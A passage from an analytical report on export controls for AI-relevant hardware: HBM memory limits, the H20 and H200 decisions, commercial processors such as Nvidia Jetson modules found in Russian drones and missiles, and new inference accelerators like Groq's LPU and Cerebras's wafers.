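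## Memory becomes a controlled component, 2013–2026

The October 2023 chip limits did not cover memory, although memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text. The United States restricted fast memory itself in December 2024, and in April 2025 it restricted NVIDIA's H20, whose memory was faster than the H100's.

### How stacking makes memory faster

Computer scientists worried about slow memory long before AI depended on it. In 1994 William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for the growing gap between processor speed and memory speed, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an AI Frontiers article by Grunewald and Akula. AMD began working on a faster memory design in the mid-2000s and developed it with the South Korean company SK Hynix. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published one for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in October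 2013, and SK Hynix made the first HBM chip that December.

Memory bandwidth is the number of data connections multiplied by the speed of each. A typical graphics memory chip of 2015 had 32 connections that each carried about 7 billion bits a second, or 28 GB/s in total. The connections in the first HBM were seven times slower, but each stack had 1,024 of them:

1,024 × 1 billion bits ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s.

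Ordinary memory chips sit on a circuit board, where the wires are too wide for a thousand of them to fit. An HBM stack sits next to the processor on a piece of silicon called an interposer, which has room for thousands of finer wires. Inside the stack, vertical connections run through several layers of DRAM to a control layer at the bottom. Stacking fits more memory into the small space beside the processor, and the short, slow connections use less power. Later generations first made the connections faster, then added more of them. HBM4 has 2,048 connections, each carrying 8 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2,000 GB/s per stack, according to All About Circuits.

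The first product with HBM was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X of 2015. NVIDIA put HBM in a data-centre GPU, the P100, the next year. Gaming cards mostly went back to cheaper memory, so HBM never had a separate mass market like the one that paid for each new generation of GPUs. It succeeded because supercomputer and AI customers were willing to pay for it. A forecaster who treated a mass market as essential would have wrongly ruled HBM out.

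HBM is now significant hardware. Every major maker of AI chips uses it, and AI Frontiers puts it at half the production cost of an AI chip. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make 97% of it. The same factories make ordinary DRAM, whose price rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025 as the companies switched production to HBM.

### The H100 and the H20 compared

When a chip runs a simple language model for one user, it has to read all the weights for every token, which sets an upper limit on speed:

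tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers of one byte each. They take up 70 GB, which fits in the memory of either chip. Writing a token takes about 140 billion operations. At the chips' peak speeds, this gives:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers, trillion operations/s | 1,979 | 296 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s | 3,350 | 4,000 |
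| Time to read the weights, milliseconds | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| Time for the arithmetic, milliseconds | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Upper limit, tokens per second | 48 | 57 |

The H20 takes almost seven times as long to do the arithmetic, but this hardly matters because the chip can calculate while data loads from memory. Its faster memory makes it 19% faster overall. In November 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis similarly estimated that the H20 was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference.

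That estimate doesn't hold for all inference. Serving more users at once adds arithmetic but no extra reading of weights. At about 45 simultaneous conversations, the H20 takes as long to do the arithmetic as the H100 takes to read its memory, and beyond that the H100 is faster. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because their key-value caches must also be read from memory. The H20 also has more room for these caches, with 96 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB.

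The H100 also processes prompts much faster than the H20, because that step depends on arithmetic speed. A 10,000-token prompt takes at least 0.7 seconds on the H100 and 4.7 on the H20. If the answer is only 500 tokens, the whole job takes about 11 seconds on the H100 and 13 or 14 on the H20. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 10,000-token answer, the H20 is faster, taking about 175 seconds compared with about 209 on the H100.

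Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, made the second kind of job much more common. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

### The HBM limit of December 2024

On 2 December 2024, the United States restricted exports to China of HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, a threshold that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) explains that the limit is per unit of area because chip designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth per stack by using a larger number of smaller stacks, at little extra cost.

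The limit separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin. Micron advertises more than 1,200 GB/s for its HBM3E stack, which covers roughly 120 mm², so its bandwidth density is about 10 GB/s per mm². The graphics memory in an RTX 4090 supplies 84 GB/s per chip from a package of 168 mm², a density of 0.5. The rule also covers memory that doesn't follow the JEDEC standard if its density exceeds the limit, so BIS did not have to predict the design of the next generation of HBM.

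Most HBM comes from South Korea, but the American rule covers it because BIS claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese companies. Companies from the United States and allied countries can send less advanced HBM to China without a licence so that factories there can join it to a processor. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists the main conditions for this, including a density below 3.3 and written confirmation from the factory that it returned the finished chips to the company that designed them. A typical stack of second-generation HBM, from about 2016, has a density of 2.8.

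BIS aimed the rule at China's own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. It exempted HBM already built into a processor because it considered the existing limits on processors "sufficient to address the export control concerns". Chinese companies could no longer buy HBM separately, but they could still buy the H20, which contained 96 GB of it. Four months later, BIS concluded that the existing limits were not sufficient for the H20.

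Chinese companies had months of warning about the controls. AI Frontiers says American officials had signalled them for nine months, while the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the first leak nearly six months before the rule. IFP's figure is easier to check because IFP cites a Bloomberg article of 11 June 2024. Exporters also did not have to comply with the HBM limit until 31 December.

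According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu stockpiled 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month after it. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip at the time, uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million chips. IFP estimated that Huawei could make only about one million, because each 910C needs two processor dies and Huawei had obtained just over two million of the dies that TSMC made for it. If both estimates are right, Huawei would have run out of processors before it ran out of memory, and the limit would have had little effect on its production for some time.

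### The H20 letters

On 9 April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. The government also restricted AMD's MI308. It said it was concerned that Chinese companies might use these chips in supercomputers.

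This was the first time the United States restricted a finished AI chip because of its memory. But the government imposed the restriction by letter, so other companies could not look up the threshold in the export control list. The phrase "combination thereof" is also vague, because it leaves unclear how to rate a chip with slower memory than the H20 but faster links.

Even companies that followed policy closely could not have predicted the date of the letter. That same day, NPR reported that the Trump administration had backed off restricting the H20 after a dinner at the president's Florida club. NVIDIA first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments. NVIDIA (2025) later put the loss at $4.5 billion and reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter ending 27 April.

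The restriction lasted about three months. In July the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce with China, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and NVIDIA sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October. In December President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue.

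### The argument over the H20

IFP published its case for restricting the H20 in April 2025, after the government had sent the letter but before NVIDIA disclosed it. IFP argued that inference had become part of building advanced models as well as using them. Developers used existing models to write training data for new ones, and reinforcement learning also relied on inference. It also argued that no Chinese company sold anything as good as the H20, and put the Ascend 910C at about 60% of the H100's inference performance.

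Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each. IFP described this as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's 200,000-GPU computer in Memphis. That is true of the number of chips, but an H20 has only 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. The order matched about 200,000 H100s (roughly one Colossus) in arithmetic speed and almost 1.6 million (about eight) in memory bandwidth. It therefore looked more dangerous if one expected the buyers to run models rather than train them from scratch.

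IFP also considered many of the sales already illegal. American rules banned exports for Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second and fit within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach this speed and easily fit in that space. To stay below the limit, the buyers would have had to split their order among almost 500 separate systems.

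IFP's figure of 2,700 chips may be too low because it relies on a fast NVIDIA format that stores numbers in 32 bits but calculates with only 19 of them. With true 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold is about 4,500 chips. The buyers would still have needed nearly 300 systems, so the argument about the order holds up well.

IFP's evidence of an earlier violation is weaker. IFP estimated that Tencent would have needed four to nine months to train Hunyuan-Large on 2,700 H20s, and concluded that it had probably used more. IFP assumed that training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, but the model's published size and training data suggest about 2.2 × 10²⁴. At the lower figure, training would have taken about two and a half to five months, which is long but not implausible.

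Finally, IFP argued that each H20 took up manufacturing capacity that NVIDIA could have used for American customers. NVIDIA could already sell everything it made, so it would have lost less from a ban than the Chinese order was worth.

The main argument for selling the chips was that Chinese companies would then buy fewer from Huawei. AI Frontiers gives this as part of the administration's reason for allowing the H200. Huawei's sales to Chinese customers pay for its next chips. Flynn had predicted in 2020 that restricting chips would lead China to make its own.

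This argument depends on what limits Huawei's production. American chips can take sales from Huawei if it is short of customers, but in 2025 it was short of processor dies and, increasingly, advanced memory, and could probably have sold every chip it made. H20 exports would then have added to China's computing power without replacing many Huawei chips. Sales lost to American competitors could matter more once Huawei can make as many chips as it wants, but the Chinese government has been supporting domestic chips anyway. The case for restricting the H20 in 2025 was therefore stronger than the case for selling it.

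### The rule of January 2026

In January 2026 BIS published a rule that included memory bandwidth as a criterion for AI chips. The rule opened case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
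| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits sit just above the MI325X, much as the limit of 2022 sat just below the A100.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which a chip can exchange data with all its DRAM. It includes both HBM and ordinary graphics memory, so a company cannot get under the limit by switching from one to the other. If a chip reaches some of its memory through its links to other chips, the company has to count that bandwidth either as link bandwidth or in the DRAM total. The measure excludes SRAM, which some newer accelerators rely on. It also does not limit memory capacity, although the testing laboratory has to check that capacity.

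How much the H200 narrowed the performance gap depends on the measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the gap in arithmetic speed fell from 23.6 times to 3.54. But NVIDIA's B300 has only 2 times the memory bandwidth of the H20 and 1.7 times that of the H200. Generating text for a single user depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so for that task China had never been as far behind as the 23.6 figure suggested, and the new rule changed much less.

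BIS has not used memory bandwidth consistently since then. In the 2026 rule, bandwidth affects how officials review a licence application but not which chips need a licence. The control on foreign data centres that followed in November counts only TPP and leaves out HBM sold on its own, according to Morrison Foerster. It therefore treats an H200 the same as an H100, although an H200 can generate text up to 43% faster.

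### When the importance of memory became clear

The rules were years behind the technical evidence.

| Date | Evidence | American rules |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | | BIS lists "stacked memory on chip" as a candidate for control |
| November 2019 | Google researcher Noam Shazeer explains that memory bandwidth slows text generation | |
| October 2022 | | First AI chip limits, on arithmetic and links |
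| October 2023 | | BIS drops the limit on links and adds performance density |
| November 2023 | SemiAnalysis finds the H20 faster than the H100 at inference | |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1 | |
| December 2024 | | Limit on HBM sold separately |
| April 2025 | | Letters restricting the H20 and MI308 |
| January 2026 | | Review policy includes memory bandwidth |

A 2019 paper by Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, described the problem precisely. But few people then used models that wrote long texts, so an official would have needed to predict chatbots as well as understand the hardware to see that the problem would matter.

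By October 2023 this was no longer necessary, because ChatGPT had been popular for almost a year. BIS could have limited memory bandwidth when it dropped the limit on links, probably the best opportunity it missed. Within weeks, SemiAnalysis pointed out the consequence of not doing so. In February 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that inference accounted for 40% of the use of its chips, up from 10% six or seven years earlier.

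Reasoning models made the mistake more serious. Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most AI regulation, including the chip controls, assumed that progress came from using ever more data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If progress came increasingly from letting models reason for longer during inference, rules based on training would fail to cover it. Caputo relied partly on reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, which other researchers disputed. Pretraining has remained important, but the warning about inference was right and came before the H20 letters.

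IFP claimed that AI researchers had known since about mid-2024 that chips like the H20 would be crucial, and proposed a technical team to pass such knowledge on to officials. But a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the delay, because BIS itself wrote in December 2024 that HBM was critical for inference and still did not restrict the H20. The April letter came exactly 17 months after the SemiAnalysis article, and in that time China acquired roughly a million H20s. The reversals in 2025 also had more to do with trade negotiations than with new evidence about memory.

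### Gaps in the HBM controls

Several of the gaps that AI Frontiers identified in February 2026 were still open at the end of the year, including the exemption for HBM inside a finished chip. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly sent China Samsung HBM attached to very simple processors, from which buyers could recover it. SemiAnalysis judged that this had stopped, but *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported that similar shipments from South Korea were continuing.

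The controls also left China able to buy much of the equipment for making HBM. The December 2024 rules extended US controls to foreign machines that contained even one chip made with American technology, but exempted companies from Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies. These companies could still sell China older lithography machines, which can print finer patterns in several passes, though more slowly and with more defects. The rules also did not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins the layers of a stack without the usual solder bumps. Manufacturers will probably need it for future generations of HBM.

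BIS left China's leading DRAM maker, CXMT, off the Entity List when it added 140 other organisations in December 2024. AI Frontiers attributes this to lobbying by Japan, whose equipment maker Tokyo Electron earned 45% of its revenue in China. By one estimate, CXMT already had enough equipment to make HBM until 2026 or 2027.

AI Frontiers recommended announcing future controls with very little notice, even if allies had not fully agreed to them. This would reduce stockpiling but could make allies less willing to cooperate, and the HBM controls depend heavily on equipment makers in Japan and the Netherlands.

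The paper also forecast China's HBM production. Its best guess for 2026 was about 7 million dies, mostly third-generation HBM3, enough for 600,000 AI chips comparable to the H100. This assumed eight stacks per chip and that 70% of the finished chips would work. These figures give 600,000 chips only if "dies" means complete stacks. A stack contains at least eight layers of DRAM in most designs, so 7 million single layers would supply fewer than 80,000 chips.

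China then advanced faster than expected in HBM technology, but not in HBM production. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, a generation beyond the HBM3 in the forecast. In October, *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reported that CXMT planned to begin regular production within two months, although only 20 to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT has to make about two to three and a half times as many chips as SK Hynix to get the same number of working ones.

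*China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. The forecast of 7 million was therefore almost certainly too high. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it, so outsiders could not easily tell how much came from Chinese factories and how much from old stockpiles.

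## Civilian processors in drones and missiles, 2022–2026

The American limits on AI chips and memory apply mostly to parts for data centres, where one GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, investigators have taken apart Russian missiles and drones and found that most of the chips inside are ordinary commercial products.

### What investigators found

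The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the first large study, *Silicon Lifeline* by Byrne, Somerville and colleagues, in August 2022. It examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign component, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). At least 80 kinds were under American export controls, as Byrne (2024) told a US Senate committee, so up to 82% were not. Many of the components are also used in household goods such as microwave ovens (RUSI, *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says*, 2022).

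Byrne and colleagues explain that Russian manufacturers must show the defence ministry that no domestic substitute exists before they use a foreign part. If the ministry enforces this rule, the foreign parts they used were hard to replace with Russian ones, though perhaps not with Chinese ones. Some of the parts were very old. A Reuters investigation carried by Cyprus Mail (2022) shows a Texas Instruments chip from 1988 in a Russian cruise missile.

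Ukraine has since put its own findings in a public database, which in December 2023 listed about 2,500 foreign components, nearly three-quarters of them American (Fornusek, 2023, *Most of 2,500 foreign components Ukraine found in Russian weapons come from*). GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, now maintains a larger database, which held 6,377 component records and 214 weapon entries on 13 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*).

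Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses GUR's data but covers only drone parts that could support AI. Bondar counted 465 processors, 122 memory chips and 118 sensors, mostly of commercial grade. American companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory chips. China accounted for less than 9% of the total.

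Another 2026 study examined only the navigation system of the Iskander-M ballistic missile. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, traced 78% of the components it identified to American companies, according to B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin*. Japan accounted for 9.4%, and Taiwan and Switzerland for 6.3% each. A sample of only 32 components would give these percentages.

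### What the counts leave out

None of these studies uses a random sample. Investigators learn most from weapons that crash or fail to explode, and they cannot examine a weapon that Russia has not yet used. Each database record represents a type of component in a type of weapon, so it does not show how many of either Russia has. The growth from 2,500 components to more than 6,000 partly reflects three more years of investigation.

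A chip's nationality is another weak point, because it usually means where the company has its headquarters. A Chinese factory may have made an "American" chip, and a Chinese trader may have sold it.

Part counts are also a poor measure of importance. Jackson found nine records for Nvidia in GUR's database, or 0.14% of the total, but these include the computers that may let a drone choose its own target. A drone might contain dozens of power and timing chips for each such processor.

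### The Common High Priority List

BIS drew up a list with the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom of 38 types of goods that Russia was trying to buy for its weapons, and published it in July 2023. BIS later added seven more, including bearings for heavy vehicles, and five types of computer-controlled machine tool brought the total to 50. According to the EU's introduction, reproduced in Respectus' *List of Common High Priority Items*, officials grouped items that had turned up on the battlefield.

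The goods on BIS's *Common High Priority List* were already under sanctions. The list identifies which ones exporters, banks and customs officers should check most carefully. It has four tiers, and according to BIS, tier 1 contains goods that are critical to precision-guided weapons and that Russia does not make itself. These two criteria are similar to the two conditions for significant hardware.

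Each entry is a six-digit customs code. Tier 1 has four codes for integrated circuits, one of which covers every kind of processor, from a washing machine controller to a server CPU. Because the codes have no performance limit, a manufacturer cannot design a chip to fall just below one, as Nvidia did with the H20. But the codes also cover an enormous amount of harmless trade.

Officials built the list mostly from components already found in weapons, so they did not have to predict which chips would matter, and few entries are likely to be false alarms. But the first version appeared 17 months after the invasion, and officials usually add a new component only after it turns up in a weapon. This delay matters less when weapon designs change slowly, as with a missile that still uses a chip from 1988. Officials can also learn little this way about a country such as China, whose weapons nobody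 is collecting from a battlefield.

### Effects on trade

In December 2022 the US Commerce Department said that Russia's access to semiconductors had fallen by nearly 70%. Reuters disputed that figure using Russian customs records, according to Cyprus Mail. The department made the claim seven months before BIS published the list, so the figure can't reflect the list's effect.

Later evidence shows trade moving to other routes. According to CSIS, direct exports from Western countries fell sharply, while shipments through China and Hong Kong rose. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) found that American chip exports to countries of concern increased after the invasion. Some of that increase may have been legitimate. The Kyiv School of Economics (2023) used a more direct method, matching parts from recovered weapons with Russian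 trade records to identify ways around the sanctions.

Production dates show that some components in Russian weapons were made after the invasion of Ukraine. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, first saw such components in March 2023. According to The Kyiv Independent, in January 2026 Ukraine recovered a Geran-5 jet drone containing an American timing chip made about four months earlier, in September 2025.

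Controls may still raise costs or reduce quality. In Militarnyi's *Russia Replaces Dutch Components in Shaheds with Chinese and Taiwanese Ones*, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, cautiously describes a significant drop in the accuracy of Iskander missiles. He does not separate the effect of missing chips from that of poor assembly or Ukrainian jamming. Higher prices would affect cheaper weapons more. If middlemen tripled the price of a $249 computer, the extra $500 would add about 1% to the cost of a Lancet drone, which is around $50,000, but would exceed the entire cost of an early Molniya drone, which was reportedly $300.

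### Jetson modules in flight

Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which costs $249, belongs to the Jetson family of small computers for robots, cameras and factory machines. Each combines a CPU, a GPU and memory on a card a few centimetres wide. Investigators have documented Jetson computers in several Russian weapons.

| Weapon | Module | Documented by |
|---|---|---|
| ZALA 421-16E reconnaissance drone | Jetson TX2 | GUR's database, cited by CSIS |
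| Lancet-3 attack drone | Jetson, model not given | Institute for Science and International Security |
| V2U attack drone | Jetson Orin | GUR, June 2025 |
| Shahed-136 MS001 attack drone | Jetson Orin Nano | GUR, June 2025 |
| S-71M Monochrome cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX | GUR, August 2026 |
| Molniya attack drone | Jetson Orin | The New York Times, August 2026 |

Jamming is the main reason to put a computer like this in a drone. An ordinary attack drone needs a radio link to its operator and satellite signals to find its way, and both are easy to jam. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U has only one satellite receiver and probably navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. When the two match, the computer can work out the drone's position and correct its course.

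Near the target, the computer looks for something to attack. The V2U reportedly uses YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises in a picture and labels it, for example as "truck". CSIS writes that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion and does not classify them, which is an odd description if the drone uses YOLOv5. The drone then steers towards the object it selects. Versions from mid-2025 had a mobile-phone modem, but those that Ukraine recovered that October and November had no link to an operator.

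Other drones leave the choice of target to a person. The operator of the Molniya that CSIS described in April 2026 marks a target, and the onboard computer follows it even if the signal drops. The Institute for Science and International Security describes the Lancet-3's Jetson as able to seek and track objects on its own. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of one Lancet strike told CSIS that the drone looked more like it was being flown by a human operator. Finding a Jetson in the wreckage therefore does not prove that the weapon chose its target.

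The evidence is stronger for the newest Molniyas. On 6 July 2026 a drone hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts found cameras and Jetson Orins but no antennas in the drones they examined, and the group of about six that attacked the station sent no radio signals. One module was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its terrain images and the code that determined which kinds of target it would attack. They concluded that an operator had chosen the destination and the drone had picked the final target, possibly the propane tanks.

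Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war. The Times photographed modules from two other drones, but did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. According to Jackson, Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins, but that identifies only the hardware. GUR's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) is more cautious about the cruise missile, saying only that the module may indicate the use of AI.

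### Far below the data-centre limits

Nvidia originally rated the Orin Nano at 40 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a figure doubled by counting operations skipped because they involve zeros. Without that doubling, the chip performs 20 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 20 × 8 = 160.

| Processor | Trillion operations/s × bits | TPP | Maximum power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|
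| Jetson TX2 | 1.33 × 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 20 × 8 | 160 | 15 |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 50 × 8 | 400 | 25 |
| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 700 |

The 2023 rule restricts data-centre chips only at a TPP of 1,600 or more, ten times the Orin Nano's. Nvidia later made both Orin modules more than 50% faster with a software update, but they are still well below the limit.

An H100 would be useless in a small drone, because its power consumption alone would drain the battery within minutes. It would also be far more than the job requires. The small version of YOLOv5 needs about 16.5 billion operations to process one image of 640 × 640 pixels. At 30 images a second, that comes to

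16.5 billion × 30 ≈ 0.5 trillion operations a second,

or 2.5% of the Orin Nano's peak. The largest version for images of that size needs about 31%. Programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed, but there is plenty to spare. Even the TX2, which Nvidia released in 2017, has more than twice the speed that the small version needs on paper. Training the network is cheap too, and takes about two days on a single V100.

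The Orins exceed the limit of 8 trillion operations a second in the lower export entry from October 2022. Exporters need a licence to send anything on the American control list to Russia, so BIS did not need to predict that small AI computers would matter. But people can buy the modules freely almost everywhere else. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it sells them to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke the export rules. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* reports that, after the discovery, Nvidia pointed out that many resellers offer used ones. Nvidia released the model found in the missile about a year after it stopped selling to Russia, so that module cannot have come from old Russian stock.

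Small purchases are hard to notice. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe, describes buyers ordering cheap processors in small batches, supposedly for industrial or consumer use. Jackson cites customs data showing that $17.6 million of Nvidia products of all kinds entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. That amount would buy about 70,000 Orin Nanos at $249 each.

### Scarce chips and sufficient chips

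A company that trains large AI models can always use more and faster chips. With slower chips, it needs more of them, more electricity and more time. A limit on the best chips can therefore slow it down even if some get through. The forecaster has to estimate how fast those chips will improve and how many the company can get.

A drone needs one processor that can recognise a truck before the drone reaches it. Once a cheap chip can do this, a faster one adds much less, and staying several generations ahead of Russia does not deprive it of the capability. The forecaster has to estimate when a small, cheap and efficient enough chip will first go on sale. For the kind of network in the V2U, that seems to have happened by about 2017, the year before BIS listed "AI chipsets" as a candidate for control.

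Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. If it launched that many every month and each carried an Orin Nano, a year's supply of the processors would cost about $6.6 million and have a combined TPP of 4.2 million. That equals fewer than 270 H100s, about a third of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. A search for military AI that tracked large amounts of computing power would miss the whole programme.

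Lowering the performance limit far enough to cover the Jetson would also cover many other products. Apple rated the AI accelerator in the 2023 iPhone 15 Pro at 35 trillion operations a second, more than the Orin Nano's original rating of 20 trillion. Each year more consumer devices pass the level a drone needs, and that level tends to fall as programmers make neural networks more efficient. In the 1990s the government had to keep raising its computer limits to exempt ordinary products, but a limit meant to stop drones would have to stay low or even fall.

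The Jetson is probably not significant hardware in the strict sense, because Russia could probably replace it. The RK3588, a cheap processor from the Chinese company Rockchip, is rated at 6 trillion operations a second, which by that rating is enough for the small version of YOLOv5. Switching would mean rewriting software and perhaps accepting slower recognition, but it would be unlikely to end the programme.

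Some chips with less computing power may be harder to replace. NAKO found that Russia had replaced simpler foreign parts with its own but still relied on imports for precise signal processing. In the Iskander's navigation system, these imports include converters that turn the sensors' electrical signals into numbers. A converter's performance depends on how finely and how often it measures the signal. It does no matrix arithmetic, so it has no TPP, and a forecast of computing speed would not identify it.

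## Judging new kinds of accelerator, 2025–2026

Before a chip is widely used, officials have to judge it from specifications, a few test results and the manufacturer's plans. The conditions that singled out GPUs are still a useful start: suitable arithmetic, programmability, a market that pays for mass production, and good software. But AI companies now spend enough to fund new hardware themselves, as they did with HBM, so a separate mass market matters less than whether factories can make the chip in volume. Large models also run across many chips, so officials also need to check memory and interconnect separately.

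### The Groq 3 LPU

In December 2025 NVIDIA paid a reported $20 billion to license the start-up Groq's technology and hired its founder (Wheatley 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). The resulting product, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), keeps a model's weights in SRAM. NVIDIA gives each chip 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150,000 GB/s, about 45 times that of an H100's memory.

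Half a gigabyte is very little. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fits in one H100 but needs 140 LPUs. Suppose each LPU holds part of the model and they take turns as a token passes through. Reading all the weights then takes

70 GB ÷ 150,000 GB/s ≈ 0.47 milliseconds,

which allows about 2,100 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 on the H100. That is 140 chips against one, but joining H100s together would not close the gap easily, because they would spend much of the time exchanging data.

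The LPU is meant to work alongside GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and, for each new token, compute attention, which reads the key-value cache. The LPUs compute the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. The two kinds of chip exchange results for every token. LPUs run on a schedule that software fixes in advance and GPUs do not, so NVIDIA had to put an FPGA between them, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) explains.

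The best independent result comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which measured an LPU system generating 3,401 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* puts this at about four times the speed of the nearest rival. Memory bandwidth would limit an H100 to 108 tokens a second on that model with 8-bit weights, even without a long context.

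NVIDIA also claims up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt, but this compares a combination of new GPUs and LPUs to the previous generation of GPUs. It assumes 400 tokens a second for each user, a speed that suits the LPU. ServeTheHome reports that adding LPUs to the new GPUs increases speed per user up to fivefold, but that total output per watt falls as the LPUs take on more of the work, so a company that processes documents overnight would do better with GPUs alone.

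The LPU entered full production in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first customer to commit to it. Samsung makes it, so it does not compete for TSMC's manufacturing capacity, and it uses no HBM. NVIDIA has added it to CUDA and is developing a successor. The chip therefore meets most of the conditions for becoming important, at least for companies that sell fast inference.

Groq's design is a minor case of spillover, since it was originally for convolutional networks, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip*. Its weakness has always been memory capacity, and the new chip has only a little over twice the SRAM of the first one, which Groq announced in 2019. NVIDIA's example of a demanding customer uses a model with two trillion weights. Keeping all the weights in SRAM at 8 bits each would take 4,000 LPUs, or almost 16 full racks.

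Demand for coding agents would make the LPU more important, because an agent may call a model hundreds of times in a row and the delays add up. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them together, would also make it more important. The draft model needs little memory, so it can run on the LPU while the GPUs do the checking.

### Cerebras's wafers

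The cores on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips exchange data over short wires in the silicon instead of slower links between chips, and spare cores replace defective ones. The WSE-3, from 2024, has 900,000 cores and 44 GB of SRAM, the same amount of SRAM as 88 LPUs.

In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured 2,522 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware running Llama 4 Maverick, a model of 400 billion weights that uses 17 billion for each token. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs reached 1,038. ServeTheHome thinks that Cerebras was also the nearest rival in the Gemma test, which would put it at about 850 tokens a second. The rival's result came from a public service, where customers may share machines, so it is weak evidence of how the two chips compare.

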